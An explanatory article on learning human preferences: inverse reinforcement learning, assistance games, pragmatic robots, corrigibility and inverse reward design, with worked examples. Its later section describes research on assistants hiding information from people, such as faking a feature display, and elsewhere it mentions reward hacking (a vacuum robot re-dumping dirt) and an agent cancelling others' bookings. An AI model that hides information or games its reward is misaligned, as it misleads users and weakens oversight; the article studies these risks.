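# Robots that infer what people want and question what people choose

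## Why a robot might be built without a fixed goal

Engineers usually specify an artificial intelligence (AI) system's goal in advance, and the system searches for the actions that best achieve it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and lead author of a widely used AI textbook, has proposed a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from what they do. He has developed the idea mainly with the roboticist Anca Dragan and with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose doctoral thesis he and Dragan supervised. Because people make mistakes, such a machine sometimes has reason to check whether an order or a choice reflects what the person wants. The machine need not have a physical body, since *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses the word "robot" for any autonomous system.

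### What a written goal leaves out

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls the usual approach, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it, the "standard model". In reinforcement learning, one common form of this approach, the objective is a reward function, which scores each outcome or action according to how good it is for the person. For a program that plays Atari games, the reward can be the game score. The program tries out behaviours and repeats more often those that bring more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation to collect as much reward as possible over time.

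Engineers specify goals because nobody can write out, instruction by instruction, a program that steers a mobile robot through a cluttered room. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out that the vast majority of possible programs do nothing of interest when they run on realistic camera or sensor input. Stating a goal is much easier. A general-purpose optimisation method then turns the goal into behaviour, roughly as a compiler turns source code into something a computer can run. But the optimiser works only from the stated goal, so anything the designer forgot to mention has no influence on the behaviour it produces.

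The old illustration of a badly chosen goal is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and family to the wish. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure they have given it the right purpose. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes his warning and adds a textbook example. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each bit of dirt it cleans up, the robot's best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly.

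Self-driving cars have the same problem in a less contrived setting. When people are asked what they want from such a car, they say "collision avoidance", Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). A car built around that answer drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stalled because something like a plastic bag was blowing across the road, and its programmers had told it to avoid moving objects. They could add an exception for plastic bags, but they would also need exceptions for leaves, steam and pigeons, and Sadigh thinks the list would always be incomplete.

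That story is an anecdote from someone in the car behind. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) provides more systematic evidence. It sets out eight simple sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to those used in earlier research on driving. Nearly all had flaws, even though specialists had designed them for a single, well-studied task. Because these reward functions came from research papers, the result does not measure how cars on the road behave.

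Better technology does not necessarily help. Hadfield-Menell separates two ways for a system to fail. A car may crash because its vision software misread the scene, and improved software makes such crashes rarer. A video site's recommendation program may promote extreme material because the company set it to maximise viewing time and such material keeps people watching. That program is working as designed, and a more capable version would find more ways to raise viewing time at the viewers' expense. The problem can also arise without a numerical reward. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

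Preferences, choices, orders and rewards are different things. A preference is a person's own ranking of possible outcomes, whether or not she could put it into words. A choice is what she does when she has several options. An order is what she tells the machine to do. A reward is the number that a reward function assigns, and a reward function is someone's attempt to express preferences as arithmetic.

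King Midas wanted to be rich and alive, but he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Russell told Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want" and should not count as ground truth. He said a well-designed robot would have asked Midas whether he meant his food, drink and relatives too, and then suggested that he point at particular objects and say a magic word to turn them to gold.

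### Working back from behaviour to reward

If people cannot write their preferences down, a machine might still infer them. Russell proposed this in a 1998 conference paper, "Learning agents for uncertain environments", and two years later he and Andrew Ng developed algorithms for it in "Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning". Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual procedure by taking someone's behaviour as input and producing the reward function that best explains it.

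According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the main reason to learn a reward function instead of copying behaviour is that a reward function is compact and carries over to new circumstances. If somebody moves the fridge, a robot that has learned what a cook's movements were for can plan a new route, while one that has only memorised the movements can't.

Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that persists in the field. In the extreme case, a function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. They picked the reward function that makes the observed behaviour stand out most clearly from the alternatives, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming. This method chooses among the functions that fit without adding any evidence about the person.

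Classic IRL also assumes an expert human and a passive robot. It takes the person's behaviour to be the best possible way of collecting their own reward, and the robot only watches while the person acts as though the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use coffee-making to illustrate the drawback of a passive robot. Making a cup efficiently is a poor way to teach anyone to make coffee. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it where the spare supplies are and explain what to do about a pot left on the hot plate, and the robot might ask about the button with the puffy steam symbol. Allowing for this kind of exchange leads to the assistance game, in which human and robot share the human's reward function but only the human knows it.

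The same paper also addresses a simpler worry, that a robot which learns from people will end up wanting what they want. A robot that has watched someone's mornings should conclude that coffee matters to her, without starting to want coffee itself. The designers therefore fix one objective, getting good outcomes for the person, and the robot learns what those outcomes are.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

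Dropping the expert human takes some probability theory. Instead of settling on a single reward function, the robot spreads its belief over several candidates and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is the robot's belief before it sees the behaviour. The middle term is how likely the behaviour would be if that reward function were the true one. The sign ∝ ("proportional to") means that the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1. Researchers call the revised probabilities the posterior belief.

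Suppose a household robot starts with a 30% probability that its owner prefers coffee and a 70% probability that she prefers tea. It assumes that people who prefer coffee take coffee on 90% of mornings, and that people who prefer tea take coffee on 20%, out of habit or inattention. This morning she takes coffee. Out of 100 people like her, 30 prefer coffee, and 27 of them take it; 70 prefer tea, and 14 of them take coffee anyway. So 27 of the 41 coffee-takers prefer coffee, and the robot's belief that she does rises from 30% to 66%. A second coffee the next day raises it to 90%. If the robot had assumed that people always choose what they prefer, the percentages would have been 100 and 0, and a single coffee taken out of inattention would have made it certain, wrongly, that she prefers coffee.

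The 90% and 20% had to come from somewhere. The usual source in this literature is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann-rational model, which Ramachandran and Amir brought into IRL in 2007 and Ziebart and colleagues developed in another form in 2008. A noisily rational person chooses better options more often than worse ones, and her errors get rarer the more they cost. As Milli and colleagues write it, the probability of each option follows

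P(choice) ∝ exp(value / β)

where exp is the exponential function and β is the noise level. As β approaches 0 the person always picks the best option, and as β grows very large she picks at random. To get actual probabilities, one computes exp(value/β) for every option and divides each result by the total. Take someone for whom coffee is worth 3 and tea is worth 1:

| Noise level | exp(value/β), coffee | exp(value/β), tea | P(coffee) | P(tea) |
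|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 20.09 | 2.72 | 88% | 12% |
| β = 10 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 55% | 45% |

With two options, only the difference in value matters, and the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−difference/β)). *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this form for a person who either lets a robot proceed or switches it off. Mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. If coffee were worth 6 instead of 3, the person with β = 1 would take tea by mistake less than 1% of the time, down from 12%.

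The noise level a robot assumes, β, determines how much it learns from each choice. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that a person values coffee over tea by 2 or tea over coffee by 2. If it assumes β = 1, seeing the person choose coffee once raises its belief that they prefer coffee from 50% to 88%. If it assumes β = 10, the same choice raises that belief to only 55%, and the person would have to choose coffee ten times in a row for it to reach 88%. The robot will therefore draw conclusions too quickly if its designer sets β too low, and will hardly learn if β is too high.

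Most tasks involve more than one step. The "value" in the formula then stands for everything the person can expect to collect if she takes this action now and acts as well as possible afterwards, and the robot multiplies the probabilities of the successive actions together. The computing cost rises quickly. For each candidate reward function the program has to work out what the person would have done, and Hadfield-Menell notes that solving the planning problem afresh every time is often unacceptably slow. (His thesis multiplies value by β where the formula above divides, so a large β there means a person who rarely errs.)

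The model is a crude picture of human beings. *The Off-Switch Game* itself describes it as a very simple kind of suboptimality, meaning any gap between what people do and what would best serve their own preferences. In the model, people's errors are random. It leaves out systematic biases, such as impatience or a false belief, which push choices the same way every time.

### Three principles and a research centre

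Russell summarized the approach in three principles in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. He meant them as guidance for designers, not as rules to program into a machine.

The first principle makes realising human preferences the machine's only objective, so the machine has no interests of its own. Economists have long studied how an employer can get an employee to serve the employer's ends, which is difficult because employees have ends of their own. Russell argues that a robot need not have any. He defines preferences broadly enough to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future.

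Under the second principle, the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are, so it treats no order or hand-written reward function as final. Russell finds it odd that this idea came so late. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine cannot be sure of the state of the world or the effects of its actions, yet most still treated the objective as known. He also wants the machine to give every logically possible preference some probability, however small, because under Bayes' rule a preference that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

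Under the third principle, human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences. Without this principle, the robot's uncertainty would make no practical difference. Suppose a robot gives a 60% probability to its owner valuing an open window at +10 and a 40% probability to her valuing it at −5. If it cannot find out more, it should act on the average, +4, and open the window, exactly as a robot certain of +4 would. *The Off-Switch Game* makes this argument in general form. Once the owner's behaviour can reveal which value is right, the two robots behave differently, because the uncertain one can gain by watching or asking before it acts.

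Russell himself sees two large obstacles. People act so irrationally that their real preferences may be very hard to reconstruct, and those preferences change, sometimes with a passing mood. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that the Berkeley group had clarified the problem and helped to specify the behaviour that researchers should aim for.

The programme took its present form in the mid-2010s. In 2014, while on sabbatical in Paris, Russell was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the metro when it struck him that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience. He did not yet know how a machine could learn what that was. A few months later, at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, he discussed inverse reinforcement learning with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent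 machines, and saw that this method, which he had developed in 1998, could provide an answer. Back in Berkeley, he began work on a cooperative version with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. In the summer of 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gave him over $5.5 million to found the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence there. Russell directs the center, and its faculty has included Dragan, Abbeel and researchers from Cornell, Michigan and Princeton.

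## Human and robot as partners with one shared goal

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the assistance game under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In this game, the human and the robot share a reward function, but only the human knows it. Hadfield-Menell later told AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, that they wanted the simplest case. They took the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning, and added a second player who cannot see the reward.

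### The parts of the game

The game has eight components. The right-hand column shows each one in an example from the 2016 paper, in which a person needs paperclips and staples and the robot does not know which she values more.

| Symbol | Component | Paperclip example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples she owns, and the round |
| A^H | The human's actions | Make 2 paperclips, 1 of each, or 2 staples |
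| A^R | The robot's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| T | Transitions: the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join her stock |
| Θ | Possible values of the hidden reward parameter θ | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | A paperclip is worth θ, a staple 1 − θ |
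| P₀ | The prior: probabilities for the starting state and θ | Every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1, which makes later rewards count for less | 1, so no discounting |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only the prior. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. The robot can base its actions on all the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ.

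A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total reward. The human teaches and the robot learns when doing so raises the total they share, though the definition requires neither.

### Teaching with two paperclips

In the paperclip game, the human moves once, then the robot moves once, and the game ends. The robot can learn nothing more before it moves, so it acts on its average estimate of θ, written m here. The expected value is 90(1 − m) for making 90 staples, 90m for making 90 paperclips, and 50 for making 50 of each. The robot therefore makes 90 staples if m is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

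Suppose first that the human ignores the robot, as the expert in classic IRL does. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. She has a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this infers from two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips, and if she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each.

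A human who knows how the robot will respond can add its output to her own:

- two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)
- one of each: 1 + 50 = 51
- two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ

Making one of each is best when its total, 51, exceeds the other two, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, for instance, the mixed pair is worth 1, which is 0.02 less than two staples, but it raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50. The robot also has no reason to change its responses, since the average θ of people who make one of each is still 0.5.

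Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that acting as an expert is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert. One game is enough to prove this, but not to show how much teaching usually helps. In this game, teaching changes what the human does for only about 11% of the possible values of θ.

They also compared the two styles in simulations of a robot navigating a grid, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In the illustrated example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. The teaching demonstration visited both of the good areas. Across the 500 cases, robots that had seen teaching demonstrations did better on all three measures. They learned most when they assumed the demonstrations were moderately noisy. Assuming the demonstrations were perfect did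 not help, because many reward functions can then lead to the same path.

### Why the game is hard to solve

The robot has to reason about a human who is reasoning about the robot, and this nesting can continue without end. In general, the standard methods for solving cooperative games in which each player has private information take doubly exponential time.

Assistance games are easier to solve because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "if you want a sandwich, add bread; if you want soup, add tomatoes". This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. Each hidden state is just a world state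 paired with a value of θ. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its posterior belief about θ, without remembering how it arrived at that belief.

The number of rules is still a problem. If the human has three possible actions and might want any of six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. With three possible robot actions, the coordinator has 729 × 3 = 2,187 choices at each step. In general, it has |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| choices, so each additional recipe multiplies the total by the number of human actions.

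*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to avoid listing the rules. Since the human knows what she wants, a program can take a given plan for the robot, work out her best reply under each recipe, and discard her other replies. It then has to search only the robot's actions. In a cooking game with two ingredients, the standard exact method took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four. The new method solved the game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. It also works for a noisily rational human, whereas the original reduction assumed that she never makes mistakes.

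Even so, POMDPs are hard to solve in general, and Malik and colleagues say their method is still far from handling the real world. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He expected that building one directly into a system with 2021 technology would not meaningfully reduce the risk from very advanced AI, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough.

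The reduction also assumes that human and robot can agree on their policies before the game starts. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the blue object seems natural, but pressing blue for the red one works equally well if both sides expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, so a robot working with them needs to adopt it too.

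### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots

Fisac and colleagues call a human pedagogic if she chooses her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A robot is pragmatic if it interprets her actions assuming that she does this. The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener asks why a speaker chose one phrase over another. A literal robot interprets each action as if the person were only trying to complete the task.

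In one of the simulated kitchens, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, she does nothing. A literal robot learns too little from this to revise its belief. A pragmatic robot infers from the same inaction that she doesn't want salad, because she would have added spinach if she did, and it switches to soup.

They then computed success rates for four possible recipes, which the robot initially treated as equally likely. The table gives the results at four noise levels, starting at 0, where the human never errs.

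| Noise level β | Human ignores the robot, robot is literal | Human teaches, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 1 | 24% | 29% |

Guessing among four recipes would succeed a quarter of the time, so neither pair does much better than chance at β = 1. The comparison changes the human and the robot together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the human's teaching.

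Malik and colleagues provide some evidence on that. In their version, a sandwich takes one meat and two bread, and soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot begins with the meat. If the human wants soup, she adds tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, because bread goes into both recipes and could confuse the robot. In simulated games with four recipes, the pair cooked the right meal more than 90% of the time if the human taught this way. If she did not teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time when she never erred and about 40% when she was noisily rational. A small pilot suggested that real people do teach, but its designers called it very preliminary.

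### When people are not teaching

A designer may not know whether users will teach the robot, and users may differ. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether a robot does less harm by wrongly assuming that a person is teaching or by wrongly assuming that they aren't. Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and thinks there is a 50% chance that it may also walk on the grass. It then sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, therefore raises its belief that grass is forbidden from 50% to 67%. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain that grass is forbidden, even if it is allowed and the person just happened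 to take the pavement.

They proved that the same ordering holds in any game where both players receive the same payoff:

pragmatic robot, teaching human ≥ literal robot, teaching human ≥ literal robot, non-teaching human ≥ pragmatic robot, non-teaching human

Each step follows almost directly from the definitions. The pragmatic robot is the best partner for a human who teaches, so replacing it with a literal one cannot help. With a literal robot, a human who teaches does at least as well as one who ignores the robot. The literal robot is the best partner for a human who ignores it, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot help either. Wrongly assuming that people teach is therefore never better than wrongly assuming that they don't.

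The evidence from people was even less favourable to pragmatic robots. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 online participants moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or take away two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own score. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also be paid for the learner's score. As expected from the proof, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot identified the reward function slightly less often than the literal one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

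The pragmatic robot did better in simulations with ideal teachers, so its trouble with real people came from how they differ from the ideal. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

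A more accurate model of people may not solve the problem, because a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. In a version of their counterexample, nine people reach a junction. Three have reward function A, and two of them turn left while one goes straight. Six have reward function B, and two of them go straight while four turn right. A model that gets these proportions exactly right makes going straight equally likely under A and B, so a robot that starts with even odds learns nothing when someone goes straight. Another model wrongly predicts that two-thirds of the B people go straight. It predicts behaviour worse, but it leads the robot to favour B when someone goes straight, and two of the three people who go straight are B. The wrong model helps here because it offsets the robot's mistaken starting odds, which ignore that B people are twice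 as common as A people. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would do just as well.

### A robot that cannot be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be impossible to correct in time. (Fernández Fisac also led the 2017 kitchen work.) In their example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner places one more. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

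Suppose the person wants the low shape and places her block at the side. If she had wanted the tall one, she would have done this half the time. A literal robot that starts with probability b for the low shape therefore ends with

2b / (1 + b)

even if it assumes that she never makes mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If b is below 1/3, the result stays below 1/2. A robot that starts more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape will thus put its block on top and complete the wrong shape. She can't prevent this by putting her own block on top, because the robot will then place its block at the side and complete the tall shape anyway.

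A pragmatic robot considers how each move would have affected a literal partner that sometimes errs. Someone who wants the tall shape does better to put her block on top, because a literal partner then knows which shape she wants and will probably place its own block at the side. Someone who wants the low shape has to start at the side. The pragmatic robot therefore takes "side" to mean the low shape and "top" to mean the tall one. As the person's noise level approaches zero, the robot's belief approaches certainty whatever it believed at the start, unless it had ruled out a shape.

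The noise level matters a good deal. By their formulas, a pragmatic robot that starts 80% sure of the tall shape, and assumes a noise level of 0.2, moves to about 71% for the low shape after one block at the side. With a noise level of 1 it reaches only about 31% and builds the wrong shape, as the literal robot would. (Both figures give the imagined literal partner a noise level of 1.)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own signal and the person gives up nothing by sending it. A simple program can check whether a game meets these conditions and, if so, solve it quickly. The paperclip game does not meet them, because a person with θ = 0.49 must give up 0.02 to send her signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method on the block-building example, without human participants.

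They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome even when its model of them is inaccurate. The block game also contains the failure that Milli and Dragan warned about. A person who wants the tall shape and gives no thought to signalling will start at the side half the time, and a pragmatic robot will then build the low shape. Suppose that 80% of people want the tall shape, that the robot starts with that same belief, and that nobody makes mistakes. The shares of correct shapes are then:

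| | Person teaches | Person does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

On these assumptions, the pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of the people teach. But the literal robot fails everyone who wants the low shape, whatever they do, while the people the pragmatic robot fails could get what they want by learning which move to make. Which robot is better for a product therefore depends on whether its users will learn the signals, and neither group of researchers has tested that.

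### When a helpful assistant hides things

In the work described so far, both partners can see everything in the world, and only the human's preferences are hidden. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each partner see only part of the world. They asked whether an assistant that shares the human's goal would ever keep information from her when it could have the same effect on the world without doing so. They call this observation interference, and they found three situations in which it can serve the shared goal.

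An assistant may interfere with what a person sees because it has no other way to tell her something it knows. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a programmer lists the available versions of a piece of software, and the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of her system. If it cannot send her a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides something from her, but if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal solution always avoids interference if one judges the assistant's whole policy in this way. They also prove that if the assistant can send free and unlimited messages, it doesn't need to hide anything to communicate what it knows. They note that in practice messages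 take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

An assistant that interferes to find out what she wants is harder to defend. Here she picks between two computers, both with ordinary processors. The assistant wants to know whether she prefers machines with graphics chips, because it will later have to choose for her. So it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. She may then choose a machine for a feature it doesn't have. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" on the grounds that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But the trick relies on her believing the display. It is unnecessary if she and the assistant can exchange messages freely.

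The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so she values the better setting at its average of 4. At a noise level of 1, the formula for noisily rational choice gives her an expected 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, she often picks the worse setting when the better one is worth only 1, because such a small difference has only a weak effect on her choice. The summary's advantage depends entirely on the assumption that people make more mistakes when they know that less is at stake. It does not come from the summary being easier to read, since the formula does not account for length.

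In other cases, the assistant does best by letting the human see more. Suppose an assistant installs software on a machine whose error logs are switched off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without the logs she should not run it, because she would lose 0.5 on average. With the logs she can run it only when the installation worked, which earns 0.5 on average, so the best assistant switches the logs on. Earlier research had found that training a system on human approval can reward it for hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes, if the human acts optimally.

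They also simulated a choice among five products in which the human and the assistant each knew things the other didn't. When the assistant knew nothing the human didn't, hiding products only did harm. The more it knew, the more hiding some of them helped. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which made the choice for her. They suggest that designers could have assistants disclose any filtering and let people turn it off.

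## What counts as evidence of what someone wants, and trials with real robots

A person can give a robot evidence of her preferences by showing it how to do a job, pushing its arm aside, saying which of two attempts she liked better, or switching it off. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed interpreting all of these acts in the same way, as choices from a set of options. They use the noisily rational formula to calculate how likely each choice would be under each candidate reward function.

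### One formula for many kinds of evidence

To apply the formula to a new kind of act, a designer has to supply two things. One is the set of options the person had. The other is a translation of each option into something the robot could do, because a reward function scores the robot's behaviour and has no score for a sentence or a finger on a switch. Jeon and colleagues call this translation grounding. The formula then becomes

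P(act) ∝ exp(reward of the robot behaviour that the act stands for / β)

and Bayes' rule turns the result into a posterior belief. (Several of the papers in this section multiply by β instead. Here, as before, a larger β means more errors.)

In the running example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. The robot doesn't know how much the person cares about reaching the goal, keeping off the rug or keeping the rug clean.

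A comparison is the simplest case. The person sees two routes and picks one, so her options are the routes themselves. If she prefers the route around the rug to the route over it, reward functions that favour walking on the rug become less likely. The robot learns nothing about the goal, because both routes reach it.

In a demonstration, she guides the robot along a route she chooses from all those she could have shown. Some of those never reach the goal, and others pass over the edge of the rug. Her choice therefore gives the robot evidence about all three things it was unsure of, which is more than it gets from one comparison.

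When a person pushes a robot arm, her options are all the pushes she could have given at that moment. A push moves the arm at one instant, but the reward function scores a whole path. The robot therefore bends its planned path smoothly through the point she pushed the arm to, keeping both ends fixed, and treats the bent path as the one she chose. Every bent path still ends at the goal, so a push gives no evidence about the goal either.

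A person who can switch a robot off chooses between pressing the switch and doing nothing. Doing nothing counts as choosing the rest of the planned route, and pressing counts as choosing the route so far followed by standing still. If she presses the switch just before the robot steps on a rug, she has preferred a robot that never arrives to one that arrives by crossing the rug. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she objected to the rug or to something else about the route.

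People also leave evidence without meaning to. If a carpet lies on the shortest way across a room and has no footprints on it, people have probably been walking around it. A robot that never saw them do so can still infer that it should walk around it too. The meaning of an instruction also depends on what the person could have said instead. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stand still, so the robot can infer that they want something else.

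The designer has to guess which options the person had, and this is often the weakest part of the method. Suppose a person guides a cup along the high path, and the robot infers that she prefers it to the low one. If a box the robot hadn't noticed was blocking the low path, she had no choice, and the robot should have learned nothing. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong set of options can lead to worse inferences.

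They also give a reason for using the noisily rational formula, starting from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose a designer knows only that someone falls short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average. Many patterns of choice would produce that average. The noisily rational formula is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumptions, and the size of the shortfall determines β. For example, someone who chooses between options worth 2 and 0 and loses 0.24 on average has a β of 1. This argument makes the formula a reasonable default for a designer who knows nothing else about the person's mistakes, but it is not evidence that people err this way.

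Using one formula makes it easy to combine evidence. If the acts are independent once the reward function is fixed, the robot multiplies their probabilities. It can also work out which kind of evidence to ask for next. In simulations on small grids with 50 different true reward functions, the robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. A person's choice of which kind of act to use is also evidence. Someone who switches the arm off when they could have nudged it probably saw a problem that a nudge would not have fixed.

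*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that the method of Jeon and colleagues, though flexible, requires prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind. That information is hard to supply for a robot that should learn new tasks from whoever is pushing it.

### A written goal is evidence too

Russell's remark about King Midas, that a request is evidence of what someone wants, also applies to a reward function that an engineer writes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into an algorithm. In its example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, which stands for anything a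 designer fails to foresee. Her reward function therefore doesn't penalise driving through lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice tested her reward function, at least in her head, on the places she expected. For each candidate for her true reward function, the robot works out how likely she would have been to write what she wrote:

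P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(true value of the behaviour it produces in the expected places / β)

None of the places Alice had in mind contained lava. The reward function she wrote would have produced equally good behaviour in those places whether her true reward function penalises lava, ignores it or rewards it. She was therefore equally likely to write it in all three cases, so the robot's belief about lava doesn't change. The robot does update its belief about grass, because there was grass in the places she had in mind.

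Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes eight steps. The robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10:

| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If 0 | If +10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through lava | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

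A robot that maximises the average takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot cautious. It draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior belief, scores each step of a route using the sampled function that gives that step the lowest reward, and picks the route with the highest total. In the table, the short route totals −14 and the detour −8, so the robot takes the detour.

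The same caution can make a robot miss large rewards. If the unknown square had been a pot of gold worth +10, the robot would still have taken the detour and given up 14 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this problem and expect robots will need to go back to the designer with questions.

The tests of inverse reward design used simulated maps and no human participants. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain, and the method reliably kept it off the lava. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree. One sensor registered new squares as the target and the other as grass, so the robot went to a target on which both agreed.

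A harder version removed the signal for lava and represented each square with 50 numbers instead. Lava made up 5% of the test map. When the written reward was a formula applied directly to those numbers, the cautious robot still avoided lava much better than the literal one. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it had no label for lava and could easily mislabel a lava square as a target.

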